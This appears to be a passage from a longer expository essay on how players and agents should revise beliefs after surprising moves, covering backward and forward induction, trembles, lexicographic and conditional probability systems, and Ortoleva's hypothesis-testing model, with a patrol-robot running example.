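Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in any game where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The proof uses what he called substantive rationality, which requires that players would choose rationally at every point where they could have a turn, including points they know the game will never reach.

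His 1998 article shows that the centipede game does not need this. It is enough for the players to have common knowledge, at the start, that they will choose rationally wherever they actually move. Suppose the latest move the game could reach under this assumption is move 5, where Ann would stop and leave Bob with 5. At move 4, Bob would know that going across could earn him only 5, while going down would earn him 6. A rational Bob would go down, so the game could not reach move 5. The same argument rules out every stopping point after move 1.

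This proof avoids the critics' objection because it does not cover what Bob would think if Ann went across. For the same reason, Bob cannot use it if she does. Knowledge in Aumann's sense is always true, so Ann's move would show that the players never had common knowledge of rationality. It would not show whether Ann was irrational, misjudged Bob or wanted something other than the listed payoffs.

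At a conference in 1998, Aumann stated his theorem about substantive rationality, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker responded by stating a theorem with the opposite conclusion. According to Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, both were right, because they understood the phrase "would choose rationally" differently. A short game brings out the difference:

| Game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
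|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann chooses "good" at move 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ann chooses "bad" at move 3 | 0 | 0 |

By backward induction, Ann and Bob both continue, and Ann then chooses "good". But suppose that if Ann continued at move 1, Bob would conclude that she is irrational and will choose "bad". He would then stop, which is rational given that belief. Ann knows this, so she stops at move 1 and takes a payoff of 2. She would have chosen "good" at move 3. Bob knows that, and would change his mind only if she continued.

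Aumann judges Bob's choice at move 2 by what Bob knows as things stand, so stopping there counts as irrational. Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe if he had a turn. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that the formal change is to add a function that maps each state of the world and point in the game to the state that would hold if play reached that point. Aumann's model has no such function, so the players' beliefs cannot change.

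In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) concludes that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's current beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. This seems right, and it means that Bob cannot determine from rationality alone how to interpret Ann's move.

The centipede game gives a similar result if the players have certainty, which can be mistaken, instead of knowledge. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will go down, but would take her for a habitual risk-taker if she went across. He therefore plans to go across at move 2. Ann is certain of this, so she goes across on purpose. Both choose rationally and can be certain of each other's rationality, but Bob is wrong about what Ann expects him to do.

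### Believing only in later rationality

Backward induction can still apply after a surprising move if players don't treat the move as evidence about how the person who made it will play later. Balkenborg and Winter showed in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that, in a framework based on Aumann's, players have to know that the others are rational at later moves, but not at earlier ones. Bob can think Ann blundered at move 1 as long as he is sure she will choose well at move 3. Andrés Perea later developed this idea as "belief in the opponents' future rationality".

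Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, shows that players need not follow backward induction even if they start the game with a true common belief in rationality. A separate condition is needed on what they will believe later in the game. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, likewise base their solution on a belief in rationality that players keep when they learn how the others have played.

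These conditions are coherent, and independent trembles would justify them. *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea, 2004) had earlier suggested a different justification, in which a surprised player still believes that the others are choosing well but changes its beliefs about their preferences as little as possible. Bob might decide, for example, that Ann prefers the game to end at move 2 rather than move 1. He need not change his view of how she ranks the later outcomes, so he still expects her to go down at move 3.

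After one unexpected move, it is plausible either that Ann slipped or that Bob is slightly wrong about her preferences. If she makes several, a small change in his beliefs about her preferences may no longer explain them, and a run of unrelated slips becomes very unlikely.

### A tremble or a different kind of player?

Bob can compare the explanations with Bayes' rule if his model gives both of them a positive probability. Suppose that an ordinary Ann means to go down at every turn, but goes across by mistake with probability ε = 0.01. There is also a prior probability of δ = 0.001 that she is of a type that always goes across. An ordinary Ann makes *n* such mistakes in a row with probability εⁿ, so after seeing her go across *n* times, Bob should believe that

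P(always-across type | *n* deviations) = δ / (δ + (1 − δ) × εⁿ).

After one deviation, the probability that Ann is the always-across type is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 0.09. After two it is about 0.91, and after three about 0.999. Each deviation multiplies the odds that she is this type by 100, because the type always goes across and an ordinary Ann does so one time in a hundred.

At move 2, Bob still thinks that a slip is ten times as likely as the other type. He puts the chance that Ann will go across again at about 10%, which is too low to justify going across himself, even counting what he might earn later. If he goes across anyway, perhaps through a slip of his own, and Ann then goes across at move 3, he will put the chance that she will go across again at 91% when he reaches move 4. Going down would then give him 6 and going across about 7.7 on average, so he should go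 across.

The calculation assumes that an ordinary Ann goes across only by mistake. But at move 3 she might do it deliberately, because if going across convinced Bob that she was the other type, he would go across at move 4 and she could stop at move 5 and get 6 instead of 4. If Bob suspects this, her second deviation is weaker evidence about her type than the formula implies.

Game theorists usually let the probability of a slip go to zero. But with two small probabilities, the result depends on how fast each one shrinks. In the table, δ = ε^1.5, as in the example.

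| Slip, per move | Always-across type | Belief in type after one deviation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

In the limit, Bob is certain of a slip after one deviation and certain of the other type after two, because his conclusion after n deviations depends on how δ compares with εⁿ. If δ shrank as fast as ε³, he would still be certain of slips after two deviations, evenly divided after three, and certain of the other type after four. If δ shrank more slowly than ε, one deviation would be enough to make him certain of the other type. Trembling-hand equilibrium corresponds to setting δ to exactly zero, so no number of deviations can count against Bob's model of Ann.

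The powers of ε come from the assumption that slips are independent. Suppose instead that once Ann has slipped, she has a 50% chance of slipping again at each later turn, perhaps because she is tired or has misunderstood the rules. Two slips in a row then have probability 0.005 instead of 0.0001.

| Times Ann has gone across | Belief in type, independent slips | Belief in type, correlated slips |
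|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 91% | 17% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 29% |

Each further deviation now only doubles the odds of the always-across type, so Bob would need eight in a row before his belief in it passed 90%. If ε and δ shrink as in the previous table while the chance of a repeat stays at 50%, slips now remain the favoured explanation in the limit, however many times Ann goes across.

Bob should nevertheless act differently after the first deviation. He is still 91% sure that it was a slip, but he now puts the chance of another at about 55%, so he should go across at move 2. This decision depends more on what Ann will do next than on how he classifies her last move. A correlated tremble makes his old forecast of her behaviour useless without changing his view of her intentions.

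Rosenthal asked whether a player who is surprised to have a turn should ignore the evidence that the other player is not following any equilibrium strategy. He proposed treating other players' moves like chance events and assigning them subjective probabilities. A player might depart from backward induction by mistake, because a full analysis was not worth the effort, because it doubted that the stated payoffs were complete, or because it had a different view of what is rational.

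In one example, he assumed that players are more likely to choose the better of two moves when more is at stake. The last player has 1 to gain from stopping and does so with probability 0.9. Because the last player might continue, the player before expects 7.3 from continuing, compared with 8 from stopping, and stops with probability 0.78. The probability of stopping keeps falling at earlier moves and reaches zero before the calculation gets back to the start of the game. With errors of this kind, Ann is expected to continue at move 1, so Bob learns very little from that move about whether she is unusual.

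### When is it worth checking?

An agent does not have to decide that its model is wrong before doing something about the possibility. Suppose that trusting a wrong model costs 100, that a check costs 5 and always finds a fault if there is one, and that trusting a correct model costs nothing. If P is the probability that the model is wrong, trusting it has an expected cost of 100 × P. The agent should therefore check when

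100 × P > 5, or P > 0.05.

Before any deviation, P is 0.001 in the example, and the expected loss from trusting the model is 0.1. After one deviation, P is about 0.09 and the expected loss is about 9, so the check is worth running even though the agent still thinks a slip is ten times as likely as a wrong model. Similarly, if the patrol robot's next junction has a staircase on the right, it can reasonably stop for a code inspection while believing that its motor probably slipped.

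The check's accuracy also matters. A check that finds only half of all faults saves an average of 50 × P, so it is worth 5 only if P exceeds 0.1, and a single deviation is no longer enough. If the always-across type had a prior probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, P after one deviation would be just under 0.05, and even the perfect check would not be worthwhile. Few agents could defend a prior that precisely. When the answer is this close, it is better to start with the ratio between the two costs, which is usually easier to estimate than the probability.

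### Deviations as signs of different payoffs

In 1988, Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine examined what happens to equilibrium theory if players treat unexpected moves as evidence about payoffs. They assume that every player chooses well, but that the analyst's description of the game may be slightly wrong because there is a small chance that a player's payoffs are different. A player who makes an unexpected move then probably has different payoffs.

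This makes it much harder to reject an equilibrium. In the short game above, backward induction rejects the outcome in which Ann stops at once, because she would choose "good" at move 3. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that Ann's payoffs make it best for her to continue and then choose "bad", whatever Bob does. If an ordinary Ann stops at once, only an unusual Ann continues. Bob therefore knows that Ann is unusual if he gets a turn, and he stops. An ordinary Ann would get only 1 by continuing, so she prefers to stop and take 2.

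In this equilibrium, nobody makes an error, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. The equilibrium also holds however small the chance that Ann is unusual, as long as that chance isn't zero. An analyst who rejects the outcome must therefore be completely sure of the payoffs, not just almost sure.

Trembles would give the opposite answer if they were common enough. Suppose an ordinary Ann also sometimes continues by mistake, but chooses "good" when she has another turn. Bob gets 1 by stopping, and 3 by continuing if Ann is ordinary. He should stop only if the chance that she is unusual is above two-thirds, which means unusual Anns must be more than twice as common as ordinary Anns who continue by mistake. Below that threshold, he should continue, as backward induction recommends.

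Some equilibria remain unreasonable even with uncertain payoffs. In the market-entry game, a tiny chance that the monopolist enjoys price wars does not make its threat to start one effective, because the other firm would still expect almost 2 million dollars from entering.

Dekel and Gul turn this concern into a test. A method of solving games is robust if it never excludes an outcome that it would have accepted in some game where the players are almost certain of the original payoffs. They look for the strictest robust method among those that start by removing strategies that are always worse than some alternative. That method begins with a single round that removes every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. After that, it removes only strategies that are always worse than some alternative. In the short game, this method does not rule out Ann stopping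 at once. Much of the refinement programme excludes more outcomes than this test allows.

### Forward induction

An unexpected move may also be a sensible choice by a player whose payoffs are exactly those in the model. An agent using forward induction treats the move as deliberate and infers from it what the player plans or believes.

In one game, player 1 can either stay out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or go in. If player 1 goes in, both players simultaneously choose A or B.

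| After player 1 goes in | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 stays out because player 2 would choose B if player 1 entered. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, since both players choosing B is an equilibrium of the part of the game after entry. It can also be trembling-hand perfect.

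But suppose player 2 sees player 1 go in. Player 1 has turned down 2, and choosing B can earn it at most 1, so the only reason to go in is to try for 3 by choosing A. If player 2 draws this conclusion, it also chooses A, because 1 is better than 0. Player 1 can foresee this, so it should go in.

To choose A, player 2 needs to be fairly confident that the entry was deliberate. Choosing A earns it 1 if player 1 also chooses A, and choosing B earns it 3 if player 1 also chooses B, so A is better only if player 2 thinks player 1 is more than 75% likely to choose A. Suppose that a player 1 who entered by accident expects player 2 to choose B and so chooses B too. Player 2 should then choose A only if deliberate entries are more than three times as common as accidental ones, which forward induction assumes.

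### Holding on to rationality

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) makes the assumption behind forward induction precise. A player strongly believes a hypothesis if they are certain of it at the start and remain certain at every later point that does not contradict it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe such a hypothesis as a working hypothesis.

If player 2 is only initially certain that player 1 is rational, it can drop that belief when player 1 goes in, expect player 1 to choose B, and choose B itself. If player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational, it must keep that belief as long as a rational player could have gone in. A rational player could have done so if it expected player 2 to choose A, so player 2 must still believe that player 1 is rational and conclude that player 1 will choose A.

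Oddly, a player can strongly believe that two hypotheses are both true without strongly believing each one. In this game, player 2 might start with the hypotheses that player 1 is rational and that player 1 expects B. Either could be true of a player who goes in, but not both, because together they imply staying out. Player 2 therefore cannot strongly believe each hypothesis separately, since it would have to keep both after entry. It can strongly believe the combination, but entry refutes the combination, and player 2 can then give up either part. To get the forward-induction answer, the theorist has to specify that the belief in rationality takes priority over the belief about what player 1 expects.

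A similar choice arises in longer games. Battigalli and Siniscalchi have players explain each surprise by assuming that the others are as strategically sophisticated as the evidence permits. In a four-move centipede game, Bob at first expects Ann to go down immediately. If she goes across, he still believes that she is rational and that she thinks he is rational, but decides that she has underestimated how well he reasons about her. He expects her to go down at move 3, so he goes down at move 2, and forward induction agrees with backward induction in this game.

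They can also disagree about what to do after the same surprise. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use an example by Reny, with four moves as before but different payoffs:

| Game ends at | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 (Ann goes down) | 3 | 0 |
| Move 2 (Bob goes down) | 1 | 2 |
| Move 3 (Ann goes down) | 2 | 1 |
| Move 4 (Bob goes down) | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody goes down | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, Bob would go down at move 4, so Ann would go down at move 3. If she unexpectedly goes across at move 1, Bob should go down and take 2, because going across would leave him with 1. By forward induction, Bob should instead consider that Ann gave up 3 at move 1 and would get only 2 by going down at move 3. The only outcome that could justify her first move is 4, which she gets if nobody goes down. Bob should therefore expect her to go across again, go across himself, and take 3 at move 4.

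Both methods predict that Ann will go down at move 1, so someone watching ordinary play could never tell which one Bob uses. If Ann goes across instead, Bob's choice depends on whether he thinks she slipped or has a plan based on a mistaken view of him.

Strong belief also depends on what the model contains. Battigalli and Siniscalchi construct a version of the outside-option game in which player 2 can only imagine a rational player 1 who expects B. Such a player would not go in, so if player 1 does go in, player 2 must conclude that player 1 is irrational and may choose B. To avoid such hidden restrictions, they include every set of beliefs the players could have about each other. An agent with a smaller model may conclude that a player is irrational only because the model omits the belief that would explain the move.

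Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe what player 2 would have to believe, and leave readers to decide whether that is plausible in a given case. They call their assumptions about belief revision rather strong, and do not claim to have found the right notion of forward induction.

### Could players learn to reason this way?

Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, object that the various definitions of forward induction lack a theory of how players acquire their beliefs, or of why they should keep believing in each other's rationality after a deviation. In the paper's learning models, forward induction can fail.

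In one of their games, player 1 can stay out or enter in one of two ways, and player 2 responds without seeing which.

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| In 1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| In 2 | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |

Player 1 always loses 1 by playing In 1, so by forward induction player 2 should interpret any entry as In 2 and choose L. Player 1 should therefore enter and earn 2.

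But an inexperienced player 1 does not know how player 2 will respond and may accept a loss to find out. Both ways of entering reveal this equally well. In 1 loses exactly 1, while In 2 risks losing 5. In 1 has the higher expected payoff for anyone who thinks the chance of L is below 4/7. If most newcomers are pessimistic enough to experiment with In 1, players in the second role will find that unexpected entrants have usually played In 1 and will rightly choose R. Experienced players in the first role learn this and stay out. Clark and colleagues prove that this can be a stable outcome even when players are very patient and live long enough to gather plenty of data.

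Learning can also fail for lack of evidence. In a three-player example, no rational player ever uses a certain move, even as an experiment, because another move gives the same information and always has a higher payoff. The third player may still expect that move, because it sees the second player enter only when the first two players experiment in the same round, which happens too rarely to correct a mistaken initial belief. In simpler signalling games, where one player sends a message and another responds, learning models and refinements of this kind make similar predictions.

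The same reasoning creates a difficulty for the outside-option game. A newcomer playing as player 1 who thinks player 2 chooses B more than three-quarters of the time expects to lose less by entering and choosing B than by entering and choosing A. If most entrants are newcomers running this experiment, player 2 should respond to an unexpected entry with B, even though every entrant is rational and has given up a certain payoff of 2.

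## What should an agent believe once Bayes' rule gives no answer?

Trembles, unusual types and inexperienced newcomers can each give player 2 a belief about an unexpected entry, but all three explanations depend on assumptions about how player 1 behaves. Decision theorists have also looked for rules specifying what an agent should believe after any event, whatever its cause. Such rules would work for the patrol robot as well as player 2.

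### Starting from conditional probabilities

Textbooks usually start with the probabilities of events and define conditional probability by dividing one by another, which is how 0/0 arises. A conditional probability system starts with the conditional probabilities themselves. The agent has a belief P(V | U) for every event U it might learn, including events to which it currently gives probability zero. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces the idea to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. He credits Alfréd Rényi with essentially the three conditions in use today:

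1. P(U | U) = 1, so the agent believes what it has learned.
2. Given any U, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up in the usual way.
3. If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

When P(X | U) is positive, dividing both sides of the third condition by it gives Bayes' rule. When P(X | U) is zero, any belief satisfies the condition, so the system, like Bayes' rule, does not determine what the robot should believe. The robot must therefore start with a belief to adopt if it sees the right-hand corridor.

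The conditions constrain the robot's beliefs more when one surprise follows another. Suppose that, given the right-hand image, the robot believes with probability 3/4 that the motor slipped, with probability 1/4 that the camera misread a sign, and with probability 0 that the map is wrong. If the robot then learns from the motor's log that the motor worked properly, the third condition requires it to be certain that the camera misread a sign. If the camera also passes a test, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 again, and the system must include a further belief for that case.

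Roger Myerson brought these systems into game theory in 1986. According to Dominiak and colleagues, he showed that they are equivalent to Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition, under which beliefs come from a sequence of trembles.

An agent that prepares only for the observations it expects to need can still end up with beliefs that make no sense together. Halpern has an example with four states, which could be the robot's four explanations. Suppose each diagnostic test narrows them down to two, and the robot plans its beliefs test by test:

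- between motor and camera, it thinks them equally likely;
- between motor and map, it thinks the map twice as likely;
- between camera and program, it thinks the camera twice as likely;
- between map and program, it thinks them equally likely.

No pair contains another, so the third condition never applies and the robot breaks no rule. But the first three lines together imply that the map is four times as likely as the program, while the last implies that they are equally likely, so the robot cannot form a single belief about all four explanations that fits every line. Halpern shows that a player in a game who remembers its own moves and observations avoids this conflict, because any two of its information sets are either nested or don't overlap.

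### Layers of belief

Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proposed lexicographic probabilities in 1991. The agent has a list of probability distributions in order of importance, and it compares options by their expected payoffs under the first. It uses each later distribution only to break ties left by the earlier ones, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter, then their second. When the agent learns something, it drops every distribution that gave that observation probability zero and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

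The robot's list could have three layers:

| Layer | Assumption | Right-hand image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All went as planned | impossible |
| 1 | The motor slipped | possible |
| 2 | The map is wrong | possible |

When the robot sees the right-hand corridor, it discards layer 0 and becomes certain that the motor slipped. If the log then shows that the motor did not slip, the robot discards layer 1 and becomes certain that the map is wrong. If layers 1 and 2 were swapped, the same image would make it certain at once that the map is wrong. Whoever orders the layers therefore decides, before the robot sets out, whether it will first attribute such an image to a tremble, such as a motor slip, or to a fault in its model.

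The designers could also put both explanations into one layer, with weights of, say, 3/4 and 1/4. Evidence could then gradually shift the robot's belief from one to the other, which can't happen when they are in separate layers. Suppose they are in separate layers, and the robot notices a door number that it would certainly see if the map were wrong, but would see only one time in 1,000 if the motor had slipped. The door number is still possible under layer 1, so the robot remains certain that the motor slipped. If it had started with ordinary odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a slip, it would now favour a map error by 10 to 1. Separate layers make sense only if no amount of such evidence should change the robot's belief, and that is true of few real pairs of explanations.

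Lexicographic probabilities also affect choices before anything surprising happens. In Halpern's example, the first layer gives states A and B probability 1/2 each, and the second layer gives A probability 1. The agent prefers a bet that pays 1 in A to a bet that pays 1 in B, but switches to the bet on B if it pays even slightly more. No conditional probability system produces this pattern.

If there are finitely many states and no two layers share a state, each list of layers corresponds to exactly one conditional probability system, and vice versa. Dominiak and colleagues prove a version of this for their ranked fallback beliefs, which they call ordered surprises. In the list recovered from a system, the top layer is the agent's current beliefs. The next layer is what the agent would believe on learning that everything it now considers possible is false, and later layers are found the same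 way. The agent in Dominiak and colleagues' model uses only one layer at a time, so it ordinarily chooses as a standard expected-payoff maximiser would, and zero-probability states do not break ties between its options.

### Infinitely small probabilities

Some mathematicians and philosophers prefer to avoid zeros altogether. They extend the number line with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. If ε is an infinitesimal, the robot's model could give a motor slip probability ε² and a map error probability ε³. Bayes' rule then works after the right-hand image:

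P(slip | image) = ε² / (ε² + ε³) = 1 / (1 + ε),

which falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal amount. The arithmetic is that of vanishing trembles, except that the small number stays where it is and nobody has to take a limit.

Powers of ε also rank explanations of repeated errors, as they did when Ann kept going across in the centipede game. Two independent slips have probability ε⁴, which is infinitely smaller than the ε³ probability of a map that swaps left and right throughout the building. The robot would therefore attribute two wrong turns to the map.

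Halpern proves that lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent for decisions when there are finitely many states. For each lexicographic list of probabilities, some infinitesimal model ranks all bets with ordinary payoffs in the same order, and for each infinitesimal model, some list does the same. With infinitely many states, infinitesimal probabilities can express more than lexicographic ones.

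Conditional probability systems and lists can also differ in what they can express when there are infinitely many possibilities. Halpern credits one example to Robert Stalnaker. Suppose someone has picked a whole number and you regard every number as equally likely. Each number then has probability zero, but if you learned that the number was one of a certain ten, you would give each of them probability 1/10. A conditional probability system can express these beliefs, but a list can't, because the first layer to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number the same probability, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities add up to more than 1. The example requires giving up the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. If that rule is kept, conditional probability systems again correspond to suitably defined lists.

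Infinite cases come up in game theory, where a player may have to consider every belief the other players could have about it. For a robot with four explanations, the choice among the three formalisms is mostly a matter of convenience, because its designers have to provide the same ranking in each.

### Testing a model and replacing it

Agents in all these systems keep their original beliefs until something happens that those beliefs rule out completely. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes an agent that can give up its beliefs earlier. His 2010 working paper of the same title describes an investor who relies on one economic model. Then a financial crisis occurs, though the model gave it a very small probability. The investor could update within the model, but might reasonably wonder whether it was the right model to use.

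In Ortoleva's hypothesis testing model, the agent has several candidate priors, each a probability distribution over what can happen. It also has a prior over priors, which gives each candidate a weight, and a threshold between 0 and 1.

1. Before any news arrives, the agent adopts the candidate with the largest weight and acts as if that candidate were true. It does not average over the candidates.
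2. When news arrives, it checks what probability the adopted prior gave to the news. If this is above the threshold, the agent keeps the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.
3. If the probability is at or below the threshold, the agent rejects the prior and goes back to the full set of candidates. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the news, adopts the candidate with the largest product, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

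Because the third step works the same way whether the probability was small or exactly zero, the rule covers impossible observations too.

Suppose an agent watches a coin land heads ten times in a row. It has three candidates and a threshold of 0.01.

| Candidate | Weight | Chance of ten heads | Product | Full Bayesian's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1% |
| Two-headed coin | 0.06 | 1 | 0.0600 | 80% |
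| Coin with 0.9 heads | 0.04 | 0.349 | 0.0139 | 19% |

The agent starts out certain that the coin is fair. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, which is below the threshold, so the agent rejects that candidate. It then adopts the two-headed coin outright, because that candidate has the largest product. A full Bayesian, who weighs all three candidates throughout, gives the two-headed coin a probability of only about 0.80 and still expects tails on the next flip with probability 2.5%, an outcome Ortoleva's agent now considers impossible.

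The agent underreacts to the first six heads and overreacts to the seventh. Six heads in a row have probability 1/64 under a fair coin, which is above the threshold, so the agent still gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads, while the full Bayesian gives it 90%. A seventh head lowers the probability to 1/128, which is below the threshold, and the agent's forecast jumps from 50% to 100%.

If the eleventh flip is tails, the coin can't be two-headed. The fair-coin hypothesis also fails its test after ten heads and a tail. The hypothesis that the coin lands heads with probability 0.9 now has the largest product of prior and likelihood, so the agent adopts it. A full Bayesian would instead give that hypothesis 76% and the fair coin 24%.

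An agent that rejects a belief may end up adopting it again. Under a fair coin, any particular sequence of ten flips has probability 1/1,024, so an ordinary mixture with five heads also fails the test. The fair coin then has by far the largest product, so the agent returns to it, and the threshold has only triggered a review. The agent must also test its whole record, because if it tested just the latest flip, every head would have probability 1/2 and it would never reject the fair coin.

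### What the switch costs

Bayesian agents satisfy a requirement called dynamic consistency. If two bets differ only in what they pay when some event happens, learning that the event has happened should not change which bet the agent prefers. Ortoleva's agent can violate this requirement, so someone could take its money by offering it bets.

Suppose that before the first flip the agent owns a ticket that pays 10 if ten heads are followed by another head. It can swap this for a ticket that pays 15 if ten heads are followed by a tail. The swap has a fee of 1, due only if the ten heads occur. The agent is certain the coin is fair, so it expects the tickets to be worth 5 and 7.5 if ten heads come up, and it swaps. Ten heads come up. Now the agent is certain the coin has two heads, so it pays another 1 to swap back. It has its original ticket again and is 2 poorer. The full Bayesian knew from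 the start that ten heads would point to a trick coin and would have refused the first swap.

Ortoleva proves that setting the threshold to zero restores dynamic consistency. But the agent in the example would then still believe the coin is fair after a thousand heads, because a fair coin can produce them. Consistency over time is of little use to an agent stuck with a wrong belief. The full Bayesian avoids both problems, but must keep every candidate in mind and calculate with all of them.

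Ortoleva suggests several reasons why an agent might not consider every model. Working out a model's predictions takes effort, people may prefer to reason with one model, and some research suggests that agents who consider complicated theories overfit their data and predict worse. The full Bayesian's advantage in the coin example also depends on the coin being one of the three candidates. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that some departures from Bayes' rule can do better than Bayes' rule when the agent's model is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among the candidates.

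Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with a different requirement, dynamic coherence, which forbids beliefs that run in a circle. It permits some of the reversals that dynamic consistency forbids, but it also restricts beliefs after zero-probability events, to which dynamic consistency does not apply. Suppose a robot reasons like this:

- told that the fault lies in the motor or the map, it is sure it is the motor;
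- told that it lies in the camera or the motor, it is sure it is the camera;
- told that it lies in the map or the camera, it is sure it is the map.

Such a robot has no ranking of the three explanations, just as someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no favourite drink. Ortoleva proves that an agent fits the hypothesis-testing model if and only if it maximises expected payoff before and after the news, ignores whatever the news has ruled out, and satisfies dynamic coherence.

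The model needs two conditions. First, a single candidate must always have the largest product, because a prior over priors full of ties could fit any behaviour. Second, every event the agent could learn about must have positive probability under at least one candidate. Otherwise the agent would again have no basis for a new belief. The model therefore handles an impossible observation only if someone has already thought of a theory that allows it.

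### A fallback that predicts badly

Dominiak and colleagues show that every ordered list of fallbacks is a special case of hypothesis testing with a threshold of zero. To represent a list this way, the weights only have to fall steeply enough from one layer to the next. The reverse does not hold, as an example of theirs, adapted to the robot, shows.

Suppose the weights are 1/2 on everything having gone as planned, 1/3 on a motor slip and 1/6 on a wrong map. If the motor slipped, the cause was a worn gear with probability 7/8 and a wet floor with probability 1/8. After the right-hand image, the motor's product is 1/3 and the map's is 1/6, so the robot blames the motor and gives a wet floor probability 1/8. An inspection then rules out the gear. The motor's product falls to 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, which is below the map's 1/6, so the robot now blames the map. Its belief in a wet floor drops from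 1/8 to 0, although the inspection gave no evidence against it.

A robot with an ordered list would become certain of a wet floor instead, since that is all that remains of the motor layer. This follows Rényi's third condition, which the hypothesis tester breaks. A full Bayesian with the same weights would give the map 80% and the wet floor 20%. In this case, the hypothesis tester comes closer to the Bayesian answer than the ordered list does, because it takes account of how badly the motor explanation predicted the inspection.

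### Staying close to the old belief

*Inertial Updating* replaces the list of candidates with a measure of distance between beliefs. After any observation, the agent adopts the belief closest to its old one among those that fit the observation. One family of distances reproduces Bayes' rule for events of positive probability, but straight-line distance doesn't. If three explanations have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the agent rules out the first, Bayes' rule gives the others 0.75 and 0.25. Minimising straight-line distance splits the freed 0.6 equally, adding 0.3 to each, so they get 0.6 and 0.4.

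After a zero-probability event, the straight-line rule divides belief equally among the remaining explanations, so the robot would give each of its four explanations 1/4. These probabilities depend on how the designers divide up the explanations. If they distinguish a slip of the left wheel from a slip of the right wheel, there are five explanations with 1/5 each, and the total probability of a motor slip rises from 1/4 to 2/5.

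The paper proves that inertial updating and hypothesis testing are equivalent in behaviour. An observer who knew every choice an agent would make after every piece of news could not tell whether the agent was testing theories or minimising a distance. Choosing the smallest change of belief therefore still requires a ranking, which is built into how the size of a change is measured.

### Surprises caused by the agent's own action

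*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies conditional probability systems to causal models, which specify how some variables depend on others and so predict what will happen if the agent changes one of them. In its first example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. His model predicts that the snake population will fall from 1 to 0 on a simple scale, raising his payoff from −2 to −1. But residents start breeding cobras for the money, some escape, and the population rises to 2, which lowers his payoff to −5. His model gave this outcome probability zero, so he switches to his fallback belief, which the example assumes is the true model, and withdraws the bounty.

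In the other example, a fictional tribe prays before dawn every day, convinced that the sun will not rise otherwise. Its fallback belief is also the true model, and the tribe would adopt it after seeing the sun rise just once without a prayer. But both models predict a sunrise after a prayer, and the false one gives the tribe no reason to skip praying. A well-chosen fallback does not help an agent whose mistaken beliefs keep it from making the observation that would refute them.

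Halpern and colleagues therefore add an agent that suspects its model is incomplete without knowing how. It assigns each action a probability of producing something it cannot explain, and it puts a value on making such a discovery. In the tribe's case, a day with a prayer and a sunrise is worth 9 and a day with neither is worth 0. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, praying for ever is worth 90, and skipping one prayer and then resuming for good is worth 81. Suppose the tribe values a discovery at 100 and expects none from praying. Skipping is then worthwhile if

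*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 81 > 90,

where *p* is the chance of a surprise. That requires *p* to be above 47%. The paper treats the value of a discovery as the agent's best guess, and it is hard to see how an agent could do better than guess at the value of something it cannot describe.

### Doubting the signal

The robot could also distrust the right-hand image. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study agents that are unsure whether information comes from its stated source. Under Bayes' rule, a signal's effect depends only on the ratio between its probabilities in different circumstances, so a signal that is ten times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false has the same effect whether it is common or extremely rare. Noor and Yang drop this property, keep their other axioms for Bayesian updating, and prove that the agent then behaves as if each signal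 came from the stated source with some probability and from another process otherwise.

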